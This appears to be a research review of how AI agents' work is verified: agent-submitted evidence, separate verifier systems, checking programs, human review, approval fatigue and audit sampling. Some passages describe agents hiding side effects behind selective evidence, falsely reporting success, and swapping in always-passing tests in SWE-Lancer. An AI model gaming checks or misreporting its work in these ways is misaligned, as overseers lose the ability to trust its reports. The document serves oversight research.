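As long as the selected screens are relevant, the agent never gets a lower reward for hiding the failure than for showing it. VeriGUI's reward penalizes false claims of success, but this reward doesn't. The agent is also instructed never to give up or call a task impossible.

The verifier must assume that anything the evidence doesn't show didn't happen. This rule protects against missing work, because an agent that never saved the form can't produce a screen of the saved form, but it doesn't protect against unwanted actions. If an agent books the dental appointment and deletes another one to make room, it can submit a genuine screen of the new booking. Because that screen doesn't show the deletion, the verifier must assume the deletion didn't happen.

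An agent that has misread the instruction can submit misleading evidence without being dishonest, because it will pick the screens that led it to judge the task complete. During training, the agents learned to submit about 1.5 pieces of evidence on average, and the Llama model mostly learned to submit just its last screen. A verifier with access to the rest of the run could at least look for what the agent left out.

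## Does a separate verifier that gathers evidence do better?

A separate verifier can search the whole run for evidence, including anything the agent would have left out. Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier at Microsoft to do this for web tasks. It starts after the agent has finished and makes dozens of calls to a language model, about 65 for a run with 47 screenshots.

### How the Universal Verifier works

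In one example, the agent had to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and then buy it on Amazon. The verifier:

1. writes criteria from the instruction alone, before it sees the run. Here they included identifying the face wash, finding it on Amazon, and taking the purchase as far as the agent could go without the user's permission;
2. rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the best few for each. One screenshot scored 10 for identifying the face wash and 0 for the other two criteria, while the last one scored 10 for the purchase;
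3. scores each criterion twice, first from the text of the agent's actions and then with the chosen screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's claims;
4. looks for side effects, such as a product in the cart when the user had only asked about shipping costs;
5. gives a score for the process and a separate yes-or-no verdict on the outcome.

The process score counts only the criteria that apply. For example, the price of a window seat on a direct flight doesn't count if there are no direct flights.

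Process score = points earned / points available

An earlier version of the verifier wrote and scored the criteria in a single call. It tended to produce criteria that matched whatever the agent had done, and it added requirements that weren't in the task. For example, one user wanted a live music event in Nashville and some songs by the artists. The old criteria also required ticket information and web links, so the run scored 5 out of 9 and failed. With the new criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the verifier's improvement to better criteria.

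They also stopped the verifier from penalizing the same mistake more than once. In one task, an agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and report his net worth. It wrongly chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick and lost points, but it kept the points for looking up Timberlake's net worth. The outcome still counted as a failure because the answer was wrong.

### Agreement with people

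Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. In-house experts labeled 140 of the runs and outside annotators the other 106. The table compares the verifier's outcome verdicts with those of two earlier judges. The WebVoyager judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer, while WebJudge reads the actions and a selection of screenshots. FA is the false acceptance rate and FR the false rejection rate.

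| Verifier and model | 140 runs: kappa | FA (%) | FR (%) | 106 runs: kappa | FA (%) | FR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1 | 32 | 0.58 | 8 | 31 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22 | 33 | 0.26 | 40 | 12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7 | 57 | 0.31 | 26 | 29 |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45 | 24 | 0.13 | 60 | 12 |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10 | 44 | 0.36 | 28 | 18 |

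The Universal Verifier rarely accepted failed work, but it rejected almost a third of the successes. Its kappa on the 140 runs ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 with the same prompts because the model's output varied. The published rates imply that only 59 of those runs were failures, so a false acceptance rate of 1% means less than one false acceptance per test, and the true rate could easily be several percent.

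The choice of model matters greatly. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier accepted 36% of the failures in the same set. The design also helps, since the Universal Verifier made fewer errors of each kind than the WebVoyager judge on the 140 runs when both used GPT-5.2.

Neither set tests the verifier independently. The lead author developed it over 32 experiments on the 140 runs, so it may fit them unusually well. For the 106 runs, the table uses the labels that annotators settled on after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. Against their initial labels, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs they had accepted. The published rates imply that the annotators accepted about 30 runs at first and about 17 afterwards.

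Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, but this holds only for the later labels. On the first labels, the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57, compared with 0.39 for the verifier. The verifier may have been right in many of its disagreements with the annotators. For example, one annotator had accepted a run because the agent had set all the right filters for a used Porsche, but the verifier pointed out a cheaper car in the results. A better test would have new annotators look for such errors without knowing the verifier's verdict.

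A stricter verifier can change an agent's apparent success rate dramatically. On WebVoyager's tasks, the benchmark's own judge accepted 74.6% of Fara-7B's runs and the Universal Verifier accepted 37.9%. The verifier's error rates suggest that the true figure lies between the two:

True success rate = (share accepted − FA) / (1 − FR − FA)

The rates from the 140 runs give (0.379 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.32 − 0.01), or 55%, and the rates from the 106 runs give 49%.

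### Looking inside the machine

Screenshots may not show whether a file was saved. *VeriCUA* describes a verifier that can also read files, databases and settings if the machine is still available when the agent finishes. The verifier can run only a fixed list of read-only commands, so it can't change anything.

VeriCUA first checks which apps, folders and databases are on the machine. It then writes its requirements and chooses checks for each one. It can use the agent's report to decide where to look, but it accepts only direct evidence, such as a file or a screen from after the action, as proof that a requirement is met. People who re-scored failed runs for *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) ranked evidence similarly, with the state of the system first and the agent's own notes last.

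Each requirement gets one of three statuses:

- **Met:** at least one reading of stored data confirms it.
- **Unmet:** two separate checks contradict it.
- **Unknown:** the evidence doesn't settle it.

VeriCUA accepts the run if every mandatory requirement is met and rejects it if any is unmet. Otherwise it abstains, and someone has to decide what to do with the run.

In one case, a user asked for one video, and the agent recorded three clips and reported success. A judge that was given only the final screenshot accepted the run, and so did a checking program written by a model. VeriCUA interprets "one video" as exactly one new video and records what is in storage before the run. VeriCUA rejected the run because the phone's media store held the extra clips. The case illustrates the method well but is a weak test of it, because the verifier's prompt already uses "take one video" as its example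 of an exact count.

The researchers ran all three verifiers on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard), using Gemini 3 Flash as the model for each verifier. Abstentions count as rejections in the first two columns of figures. All figures are percentages.

| Environment | Verifier | False acceptance rate | Successes accepted | Runs with a verdict | Accuracy of those verdicts |
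|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Screenshot judge | 15.4 | 69.7 | 100 | 78.4 |
| AndroidWorld | Generated program | 16.9 | 84.8 | 100 | 82.4 |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 7.7 | 87.9 | 82 | 95.1 |
| OSWorld | Screenshot judge | 27.9 | 75.0 | 100 | 73.4 |
| OSWorld | Generated program | 25.9 | 78.1 | 100 | 75.9 |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 13.9 | 71.3 | 78 | 88.7 |
| ScienceBoard | Screenshot judge | 24.8 | 60.0 | 100 | 71.6 |
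| ScienceBoard | Generated program | 21.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 76.9 |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 5.4 | 60.0 | 70 | 91.6 |

VeriCUA had the lowest false acceptance rate in every setting tested. It also rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of success, more than either alternative. Part of its advantage comes from being allowed to abstain, since the other two had to give a verdict on every run. The comparison doesn't show how well they would do if they could also abstain on the cases they were least sure about.

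A separate experiment on AndroidWorld shows more directly what access to stored data adds. When VeriCUA could inspect only the screen, it reached a verdict on 45% of runs and accepted 57.6% of the successes. With access to files and databases, those figures rose to 82% and 87.9%. It wrongly accepted three of 41 failures either way, so the extra access helped it confirm good work without making it more lenient. (Three in 41 is 7.3%, slightly below the published 7.7%.)

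The verifier had full administrator access to the phone and could read every data store that the benchmark's own checking program reads. An app on an ordinary phone wouldn't usually have that access. The labels came from the benchmarks' checking programs, which can be wrong. The researchers estimate that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false acceptances on OSWorld were actually successes. If so, its false acceptance rate there would be about 5%. But the estimate seems to rely on a second model's judgment. That model agreed with VeriCUA in 37 of 57 disputes over recorded OSWorld runs, and the same share of 28 is about 18.

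*StateAct* (2026) separates the check from the agent's account even more. When the agent tries to finish, a separate checker receives only the original instruction and access to the machine. It never sees the agent's history or reasons for stopping, so a persuasive account can't influence it. It also has to find the file or record named in the task, and it rejects evidence found only in another file that the agent made. But this checker could struggle with the three video clips because it has no record of what was on the phone before the run.

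### Why are OSReward's hard recordings so difficult?

VeriCUA can also judge recordings, using whatever screenshots and logs remain. On OSReward's hard set, its accuracy was 70.4% with Gemini 3 Flash and 73.1% with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Universal Verifier's near-human agreement was measured on a very different test, so it isn't directly comparable with these seemingly much worse results. Some of the figures below were calculated from published error rates, and the VeriCUA figures are for the version using Gemini 3 Flash.

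| Verifier and test | Accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, 140 web runs | 81 | 83.5 | 0.64 |
| Universal Verifier, 106 web runs, first labels | 79 | 66.5 | 0.39 |
| Universal Verifier, 106 web runs, later labels | 88 | 80.5 | 0.58 |
| VeriCUA, full OSReward set | 87.2 | 86.3 | about 0.74 |
| VeriCUA, hard OSReward set | 70.4 | 68.3 | about 0.34 |

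On the full OSReward set, VeriCUA agreed with people at least as well as the Universal Verifier did on web tasks. The gap appears only on the hard set, where runs were chosen mostly because people disagreed about them, so a verifier can't be expected to match people closely there.

The type of task and the agent probably matter too. OSReward includes runs by several strong agents on desktop and phone tasks, while the Universal Verifier judged one small web agent, Fara-7B. Rosset and colleagues found about one hallucination per run in Fara-7B's work, and about half as many in GPT-5's. A hallucination might be a claim that the screenshots contradict. Their verifier was designed to catch this kind of error, so Fara-7B's failures may have been easier for it to detect. No published test has compared the two verifiers on the same runs.

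When VeriCUA judges a recorded run, it loses its main advantage, which is access to the machine. If the evidence is inconclusive, it falls back on its initial judgment from the last five screenshots and the agent's log. It did this on 23% of recorded WebArena runs.

Searching for evidence may even do harm when a verifier judges recordings. OSReward's own single-call judge and VeriCUA both used Gemini 3 Flash and had nearly the same accuracy on the full set, 87.0% and 87.2% respectively, but their error counts show a trade-off.

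| Judge using Gemini 3 Flash | Errors on 284 hard runs | Errors on the other 735 |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | about 122 | about 10 |
| VeriCUA | about 84 | about 46 |

VeriCUA made about 38 fewer errors than the single call on the hard runs but about 36 more on the others. The published rates imply that it was stricter, accepting only about 80% of the successes in the full set, compared with 96.6% for the single call. Its balanced accuracy on the full set was about two points lower. *VeriCUA* reports beating three other judges on the full set, but those judges also scored below the single call.

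With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the search helped much more on the hard set, where balanced accuracy rose from 61.6% for a single call to 69.2% for VeriCUA. A single call to Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%, so a better model can improve a judge of recordings as much as an elaborate search, which uses around 350,000 tokens (the pieces of text and image that a model processes) per run. A possible compromise is to make a single call first and search only when the case looks doubtful, but the researchers didn't test this.

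### The same judge with and without access

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested how much access to tools helps a judge by having the same model judge the same runs with and without them. Their benchmark has 516 runs of 155 tasks that involve web research, files, databases and office programs. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the system's final state for the judge to inspect.

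Access raised the average F1 from 59.0% to 72.4% for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5% to 77.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The table shows where GPT-5 mini improved, in percent.

| Task | Failures accepted: without / with access | Successes accepted: without / with access |
|---|---|---|
| Web research, broad | 39.8 / 17.7 | 63.2 / 58.9 |
| Web research, deep | 39.3 / 37.0 | 62.5 / 72.4 |
| Files | 42.3 / 38.0 | 65.5 / 74.7 |
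| Databases | 45.9 / 34.6 | 73.8 / 70.9 |
| Presentations | 14.3 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 71.4 |
| Text documents | 38.9 / 27.8 | 44.5 / 72.2 |
| Spreadsheets | 36.8 / 8.8 | 64.9 / 75.4 |

The biggest gains were in office programs, though these results come from only 104 runs. With presentations, access mostly helped the judge recognize good work, as it did for VeriCUA on AndroidWorld. With spreadsheets, it also prevented most false acceptances. But GPT-5 mini still accepted 38% of the failed file tasks, and DeepSeek accepted 49%, almost exactly as many as it did without access.

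Most of the remaining errors were in interpreting the evidence the judge had gathered with its tools. Shi and colleagues found that when DeepSeek was the judge on file tasks, about 56% of its errors came from misreading a tool's output and about 37% from reasoning badly about correct evidence. Only about 7% came from skipping a necessary tool or using the wrong one. In one task, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content to a new folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge found all seven pairs and concluded that the instruction probably covered both copies, but it still accepted the run because it considered the agent's reading "defensible".

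Access helped in 11 of 12 further comparisons across four other models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose F1 on file tasks fell from 69.8% to 62.7%. A strong model without access can also compete with a weaker one that has it. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1% from the record alone, higher than GPT-5 mini with access and only slightly lower than DeepSeek with access. By these averages, only DeepSeek with access beat the best judges without it, although Shi and colleagues say their judges with access consistently did.

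### When is a hand-written program better?

A program is usually the better check when success means an exact state of the system, such as a payment record with the right amount and recipient. Someone has to be able to describe every acceptable result in advance, and the task should recur often enough to justify writing the program. A confident report from the agent or a tidy screen doesn't affect the program's result.

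*ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual parts of web pages, suits this approach well. Its programs check the state the agent has committed, so choosing the right option isn't enough if the page requires a click on "Save". For each task, the benchmark also lists nearly right states that must fail, and it hides the target values from the agent so that it can't copy them from the page.

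Programs that look up exact records also did well in the audit by Dong and colleagues, who found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures recorded by WorkArena's programs. But of 23 failures recorded by WebArena, which often relies on matching text, five were actually successes, including one in which the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations. Of 57 failures recorded by OSWorld, eight were actually successes.

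Such programs most often go wrong by rejecting valid work that their developers didn't foresee. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reviewed runs on a corrected version of OSWorld and found no failures among those its programs had accepted. Among the rejected runs, one annotator found 37 successes and another found 35. Many of the tasks were ambiguous or had more than one valid solution. *WebChoreArena* (2025) examined 229 WebArena tasks that three agents had all failed and found faults in about 134 of them. The checker was at fault in 59 and the task description or expected answer in 75. These tasks were the most likely to have faults, so the rate for the whole benchmark would be lower.

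A faulty solution can pass every software test that someone thought to write. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers discarded 68.3% of the tasks they screened for SWE-bench Verified, yet 26 of the 500 remaining tasks had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

An agent may also be able to tamper with the check. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* describes this problem in SWE-Lancer, a set of programming tasks whose tests are kept in a password-protected archive. An agent can replace files in the archive without the password, so it could put in a test that always passes and get a perfect score without doing any work. A checking program therefore has to run somewhere the agent can't change.

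### Programs written by models

Having a model write the program would save most of the work. Veritas has the model write it before any agent attempts the task, so the model can't adapt the check to what an agent did. It gives the model a list of the evidence the program can read, a library of rules from fields such as finance and airline operations, and nine principles for writing fair checks.

Zhang and colleagues compared the programs' verdicts with those of official checkers, after removing tasks whose checkers seemed faulty, and counted missing verdicts as errors. With the open-weight model GLM-5.2, kappa was 0.79 on customer-service tasks, 0.72 on software problems, 0.55 on scientific tasks and 0.47 on command-line tasks. Seven general-purpose coding agents using the same model scored between 0.16 and 0.73 on the customer-service tasks, so the instructions and software around a model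 make a big difference. The advantage didn't hold with GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI's own coding agent wrote better programs on all three benchmarks the researchers could compare.

The generated programs were mostly too strict. On the command-line tasks, Veritas's programs accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Some programs written by other coding agents rejected correct work because the model had guessed the exact answer in advance and guessed wrong. Extra information can make this worse because it gives the model more requirements to check. Without the nine principles, Veritas's kappa on customer service fell from 0.79 to 0.25, below the 0.56 that the same coding agent achieved with none of the three additions.

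In the *VeriCUA* experiments, which used real attempts by agents, the generated programs accepted 17 to 26% of failures and rejected 15 to 28% of successes, partly because the model sometimes looked for the result in the wrong place. Veritas was tested mostly on artificial solutions, such as an empty run or a correct result with one file damaged, and Zhang and colleagues warn that real attempts may be harder to judge.

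## What do human checks add, and where should they go?

A model or program can check a run only against the instruction it has, and that instruction may not match what the user meant. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who wants summaries of articles on one topic posted to Slack and all other articles listed in a spreadsheet, but whose written prompt swaps the two groups. An agent that follows the prompt perfectly will post summaries of the wrong articles, and a verifier that reads the same prompt will probably accept the run. The user can see the mistake because they know what the summaries were for.

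A person can also get evidence that the agent can't, for example by phoning the dentist to check that an appointment exists. Agents that make phone calls sometimes need a person's help because the business asks something unexpected or hangs up on an automated caller. Shivam reports in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* that Meta has tested human contractors as a fallback for its agent Muse. Google did the same with Duplex, its earlier calling system. In 2019, people started about a quarter of Duplex calls and had to step in on 15% of the rest, so they took part in roughly 36% of all calls. Human help also carries a privacy risk, and some Meta employees warned that contractors could see sensitive information.

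Finally, a person can have authority that a verifier lacks. Wornow and colleagues give the example of a physician who signs off on a prescription. A model can't take over that responsibility just by being very accurate.

### How well do people check finished runs?

Wu and colleagues asked 20 people who used AI agents at least weekly to review recordings of finished runs. The recordings ensured that everyone who got the same task saw the same error. In half of the 46 sessions, reviewers had a chat record with the prompt, a checklist of the agent's progress and the final output. In the other half, they also had a workflow view, a diagram showing the inputs and outputs of each step. Everyone used both versions, on different tasks.

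| Task | What was wrong | Correct verdicts, chat record | Correct verdicts, workflow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen job applicants | Agent accepted a fictional place as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sort news articles | Prompt swapped the two groups | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Organize a list of books | Prompt left out the separate non-fiction list | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add new customer reviews | Agent added old reviews again | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
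| All | | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

The workflow view helped most when the diagram showed the error. In the news task, people could see each group of articles going to the wrong place, and this task accounted for half of the overall improvement. The diagram was less useful for spotting a fictional place name in a CV.

The size of the benefit is very uncertain because there were so few sessions. If the sessions are treated as independent, the 95% intervals for the share of correct verdicts are about 16 to 51% with the chat record and 45 to 81% with the workflow view. The researchers' statistical model, which allows for differences between people and tasks, estimates that the odds of a correct verdict are about 14 times higher with the workflow view, but the standard error implies a range from about 2 to over 100 times.

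Every run contained an error, so these scores measure only failure recall, and someone who rejected every run would have scored 100%. The study therefore can't show whether the workflow view made people better at finding errors or just more suspicious. The participants were also reviewing someone else's task with nothing at stake. They might check their own tasks more carefully, and they would know better what they had wanted.

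People may have missed so much because of how they checked. In the session recordings, those who looked only at the output gave a correct verdict in 1 of 10 sessions. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the results, and assumed that the task had worked. People who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the prompt, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Comparing sources probably helps, but people who are careful or have already noticed something odd may be more likely to do it.

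*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly found that its 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but often never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. In interviews with 17 experienced developers, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct. That is risky when the agent chose the tests, since Park's failed coding agents had often passed their own checks.

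### Can a poor check be worse than none?

Better displays don't always help people catch an agent's errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people felt overwhelmed by long records of an agent's actions and missed errors in them. A redesigned display made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. The researchers suggest that its green checkmarks may have been part of the cause, because they sometimes appeared beside requirements the agent hadn't met.

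Such false assurance can let more errors through than having no review at all. Suppose 10 of 100 invoices are wrong and a reviewer catches 3 of them, about the rate Wu and colleagues found with the chat record. If nobody else checks, the review reduces the number of wrong invoices from 10 to 7. But suppose an accountant would later have caught half of the errors, and stops checking because a reviewer has approved the invoices. Then 7 wrong invoices get through, when only 5 would have without the review.

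This is a good argument against treating a reviewer's approval as proof, but a weaker one against review itself, because the reviewer does no harm if the accountant keeps checking. The accountant also needs to know what the reviewer looked at, so a note such as "compared the amount with the signed contract" is more useful than "approved".

### What a careful check costs

OSReward gives a rough idea of what careful human review costs. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 hours producing its 1,019 labeled runs, or about 47 minutes each. That time included senior reviews as well as the annotators' 3,384 first readings, so a first reading took at most about 14 minutes on average. At $20 an hour, 14 minutes costs nearly $5, compared with 8 to 10 cents for a verdict from Claude Opus 4.8. A yes-or-no check would take less time, because the annotators also had to write down their reasons and either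 grade the run or classify its errors.

The annotators were computer-science graduate students who had tried the software beforehand, and any two agreed on 83.3% of runs. If they all made independent errors at the same rate, each was right about 91% of the time, close to the best model's 89.7%. However, people who share a misunderstanding can agree and both be wrong. Senior reviewers rechecked 373 candidates for the hard set, in which the annotators had disagreed on most runs, and found 18 wrong labels. So a single careful reader is least reliable on the runs that models also find hardest.

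Companies sometimes pay for constant checking. Wornow and colleagues interviewed the head of revenue operations at a large company that had automated one kind of invoice processing. The bot followed fixed rules and used no language model. It was 60% accurate at first and took six months to reach 95%. A wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars, so two full-time employees monitored the bot and an outside firm reviewed batches of its work.

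That decision makes financial sense. If 5% of invoices are wrong and each error costs $10,000, an unchecked invoice carries an expected loss of $500, far more than a few minutes' review costs. The automation still saved labour, because five people working with the bot did a job that had taken 20. But the company didn't extend the bot to other work, partly because of its upkeep.

A hospital in the same study got much less from its bot, which handled two narrow tasks and saved about a fifth of one person's time. The hospital paid the vendor to oversee the bot, but its own managers still had to review the results for compliance.

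For language-model agents, Wornow and colleagues propose a mix of self-checks, simple rules and limited human intervention. A rule might flag a run that takes much longer than usual. People would make random spot checks and take over at sensitive steps. They didn't test this mix, but later studies are relevant to several of its parts.

### Approval before an action that can't be undone

Only a check before a payment or a deletion can prevent the harm entirely. Wornow and colleagues suggest a list of sensitive actions that automatically hand control to a person. The list needs to be short, because people stop reading requests they see all day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

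Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which the researchers replaced the text of one permission request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

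An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands and allowed 116. People refused six of those 116, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic ran this study to support making the classifier the default, and the published results don't include how often the classifier blocked safe commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. They were also judging whether a command was safe to run, not whether a task was complete. Even so, a refusal rate this low for an obviously dangerous command is strong evidence that frequent approval requests are a weak safeguard. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

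When the agent presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time. They may read plans more carefully because they see fewer of them, or they may find more to change in a plan. An approval request has to show enough for the person to judge it. Someone asked to approve a $686 refund can't tell that the agent is sending it for the second time unless the request shows the first attempt.

### Review between sub-tasks

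Checking between sub-tasks can stop an agent from building on an error. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check. When the result looked wrong, participants usually searched the record from the start for the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. A common error was a mismatch between the log and the screen. In one run, the log recorded a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th selected.

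The researchers turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to ask for a check. In simplified form, the expected time for a stretch of work is:

Time = time to check + P(error) × (time to find it + time to fix it + time to redo the work)

Frequent checks take up the user's time even when nothing is wrong. With rare checks, the user has more steps to search after an error and the agent has more to redo. Given each action's chance of success and the time each part takes, a program finds the schedule with the lowest expected total time.

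In a test with 48 people, this schedule reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred it. The agent was a simulation with planted errors, which favors early checks, because an extra check only adds time when a run has no errors. The model also assumes that a person who checks will notice any error. But in the earlier study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, and Wu's participants missed far more.

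The schedule minimizes time but leaves out how easy a stopping point is to judge. The end of a sub-task is often a good place to stop because the user has something definite to inspect, such as a saved form. If the agent stopped halfway through the form, the user would have to work out what it was about to do.

### Review of flagged and undecided runs

A verifier could also save time by choosing which runs people see. It could select runs on which it abstains, as VeriCUA does, or runs flagged by a lightweight detector like Advani's. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to control how often such a system flags good work.

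Many verifiers give a score after every step. A simple rule would flag the run as soon as a score looks bad, but each step is another chance for a false alarm. If each of 20 steps had an independent 5% chance of one, 64% of good runs would trigger at least one. E-valuator instead looks at the whole sequence of scores so far and calculates:

M = P(these scores if the run will fail) / P(these scores if the run will succeed)

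The method estimates M from past runs with known outcomes:

M = (estimated odds of failure, given the scores) × (share of runs that succeed / share that fail)

Suppose 75% of past runs succeeded, and the scores so far suggest an 80% chance of failure. Then M is 4 × 3 = 12, so these scores are 12 times as likely in a run that will fail as in one that will succeed. E-valuator flags the run if M ever rises above a cut-off.

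If M were exact, a cut-off of 20 would keep false alarms to at most 5% of successful runs, however long the runs were. Because M is only an estimate, E-valuator sets the cut-off from a separate group of past successes. It records the highest M that each of those runs reached and picks a cut-off that few of them exceeded. The guarantee is that, with a chosen level of confidence, new successful runs will trigger a false alarm no more often than the chosen rate. The number of past successes needed is:

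n ≥ ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − false alarm rate)

The method needs at least 59 runs for a 5% false alarm rate with 95% confidence, and at least 299 for a 1% rate at the same confidence. With fewer runs, it never flags anything.

The guarantee limits false alarms, which are false rejections, but not false acceptances, so a system that never flags a run would meet it. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a user can reverse the test to limit missed failures, but a weak verifier would then flag many successful runs. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble past ones, so it may no longer hold after a change to the agent or to the websites it uses. It applies to successful runs on average, so the false alarm rate on an unusual kind of task could be much higher.

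On six datasets, E-valuator caught more failures and controlled false alarms better than other ways of using the same scores. It can also stop runs early, which on one dataset kept up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

### Random audits

People who review only flagged runs never learn what the verifier missed. To find out, they have to check a random sample of the runs it accepted. If 59 randomly chosen runs all turn out to be correct, the true failure rate is probably below 5%, because at a rate of 5% there would be less than a 5% chance of finding no failures:

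0.95^59 ≈ 0.049

This assumes that the auditor catches every failure. If auditors catch 65% of them, as Wu's participants did with the workflow view, 59 clean audits show only that the failure rate is probably below 7.7%. If they catch 30%, the limit is about 16%.

Audits usually come too late to prevent harm in the runs they examine. But they can reveal kinds of failure nobody thought to flag, and they provide labeled runs for setting cut-offs like E-valuator's. Labels from flagged runs alone would be a poor substitute, because they include only the successes that the verifier flagged.

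### Dividing a review budget

When people can't check everything, where they check matters a great deal. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents, in which the choice of method had more effect on how often users came across problematic actions than on how well they corrected them.

Suppose an agent does 1,000 runs a week, 10% of them fail, and a company can afford 100 reviews. At 14 minutes each, those reviews take about 23 hours, while reviewing everything would take over 230. Suppose also that:

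- 50 of the runs make a payment, and each failed one costs $10,000;
- the other 950 runs cost $50 each if they fail;
- both groups fail at the same rate;
- a verifier flags 70% of failures and 10% of successes;
- reviewers catch 65% of the failures they see, in time to prevent the loss.

The verifier flags 160 runs, of which 70 are failures. The table shows the expected results of different ways to use the 100 reviews.

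| How the company uses its reviews | Failures caught | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random runs | 6.5 | $3,600 |
| 100 flagged runs, chosen at random | 28.4 | $15,600 |
| All 50 payments and 50 other flagged runs | 17.5 | $33,200 |
| All 50 payments, 30 other flagged runs and 20 random runs from those not flagged | 12.2 | $32,900 |

Reviewing only flagged runs catches the most failures, but reviewing every payment prevents about twice as much loss. Using 20 reviews a week for random audits would reduce the losses prevented by only about $300 a week. One week of audits would include fewer than one failure on average, which is too few to learn much from, but ten weeks would give a useful estimate of how much the verifier misses.

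The table leaves out checks between sub-tasks because they mainly save time on rework. It also assumes that reviewers are equally careful with every kind of run, which is doubtful for payments if approving them becomes a habit. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of the failed payments, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the plan to review all payments and 50 other flagged runs would prevent about $7,500 of losses. Reviewing 100 flagged runs with full attention would prevent more than twice as much. The company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by occasionally adding known bad payments to the queue, with the transfers disabled, and counting how many the reviewers stop.
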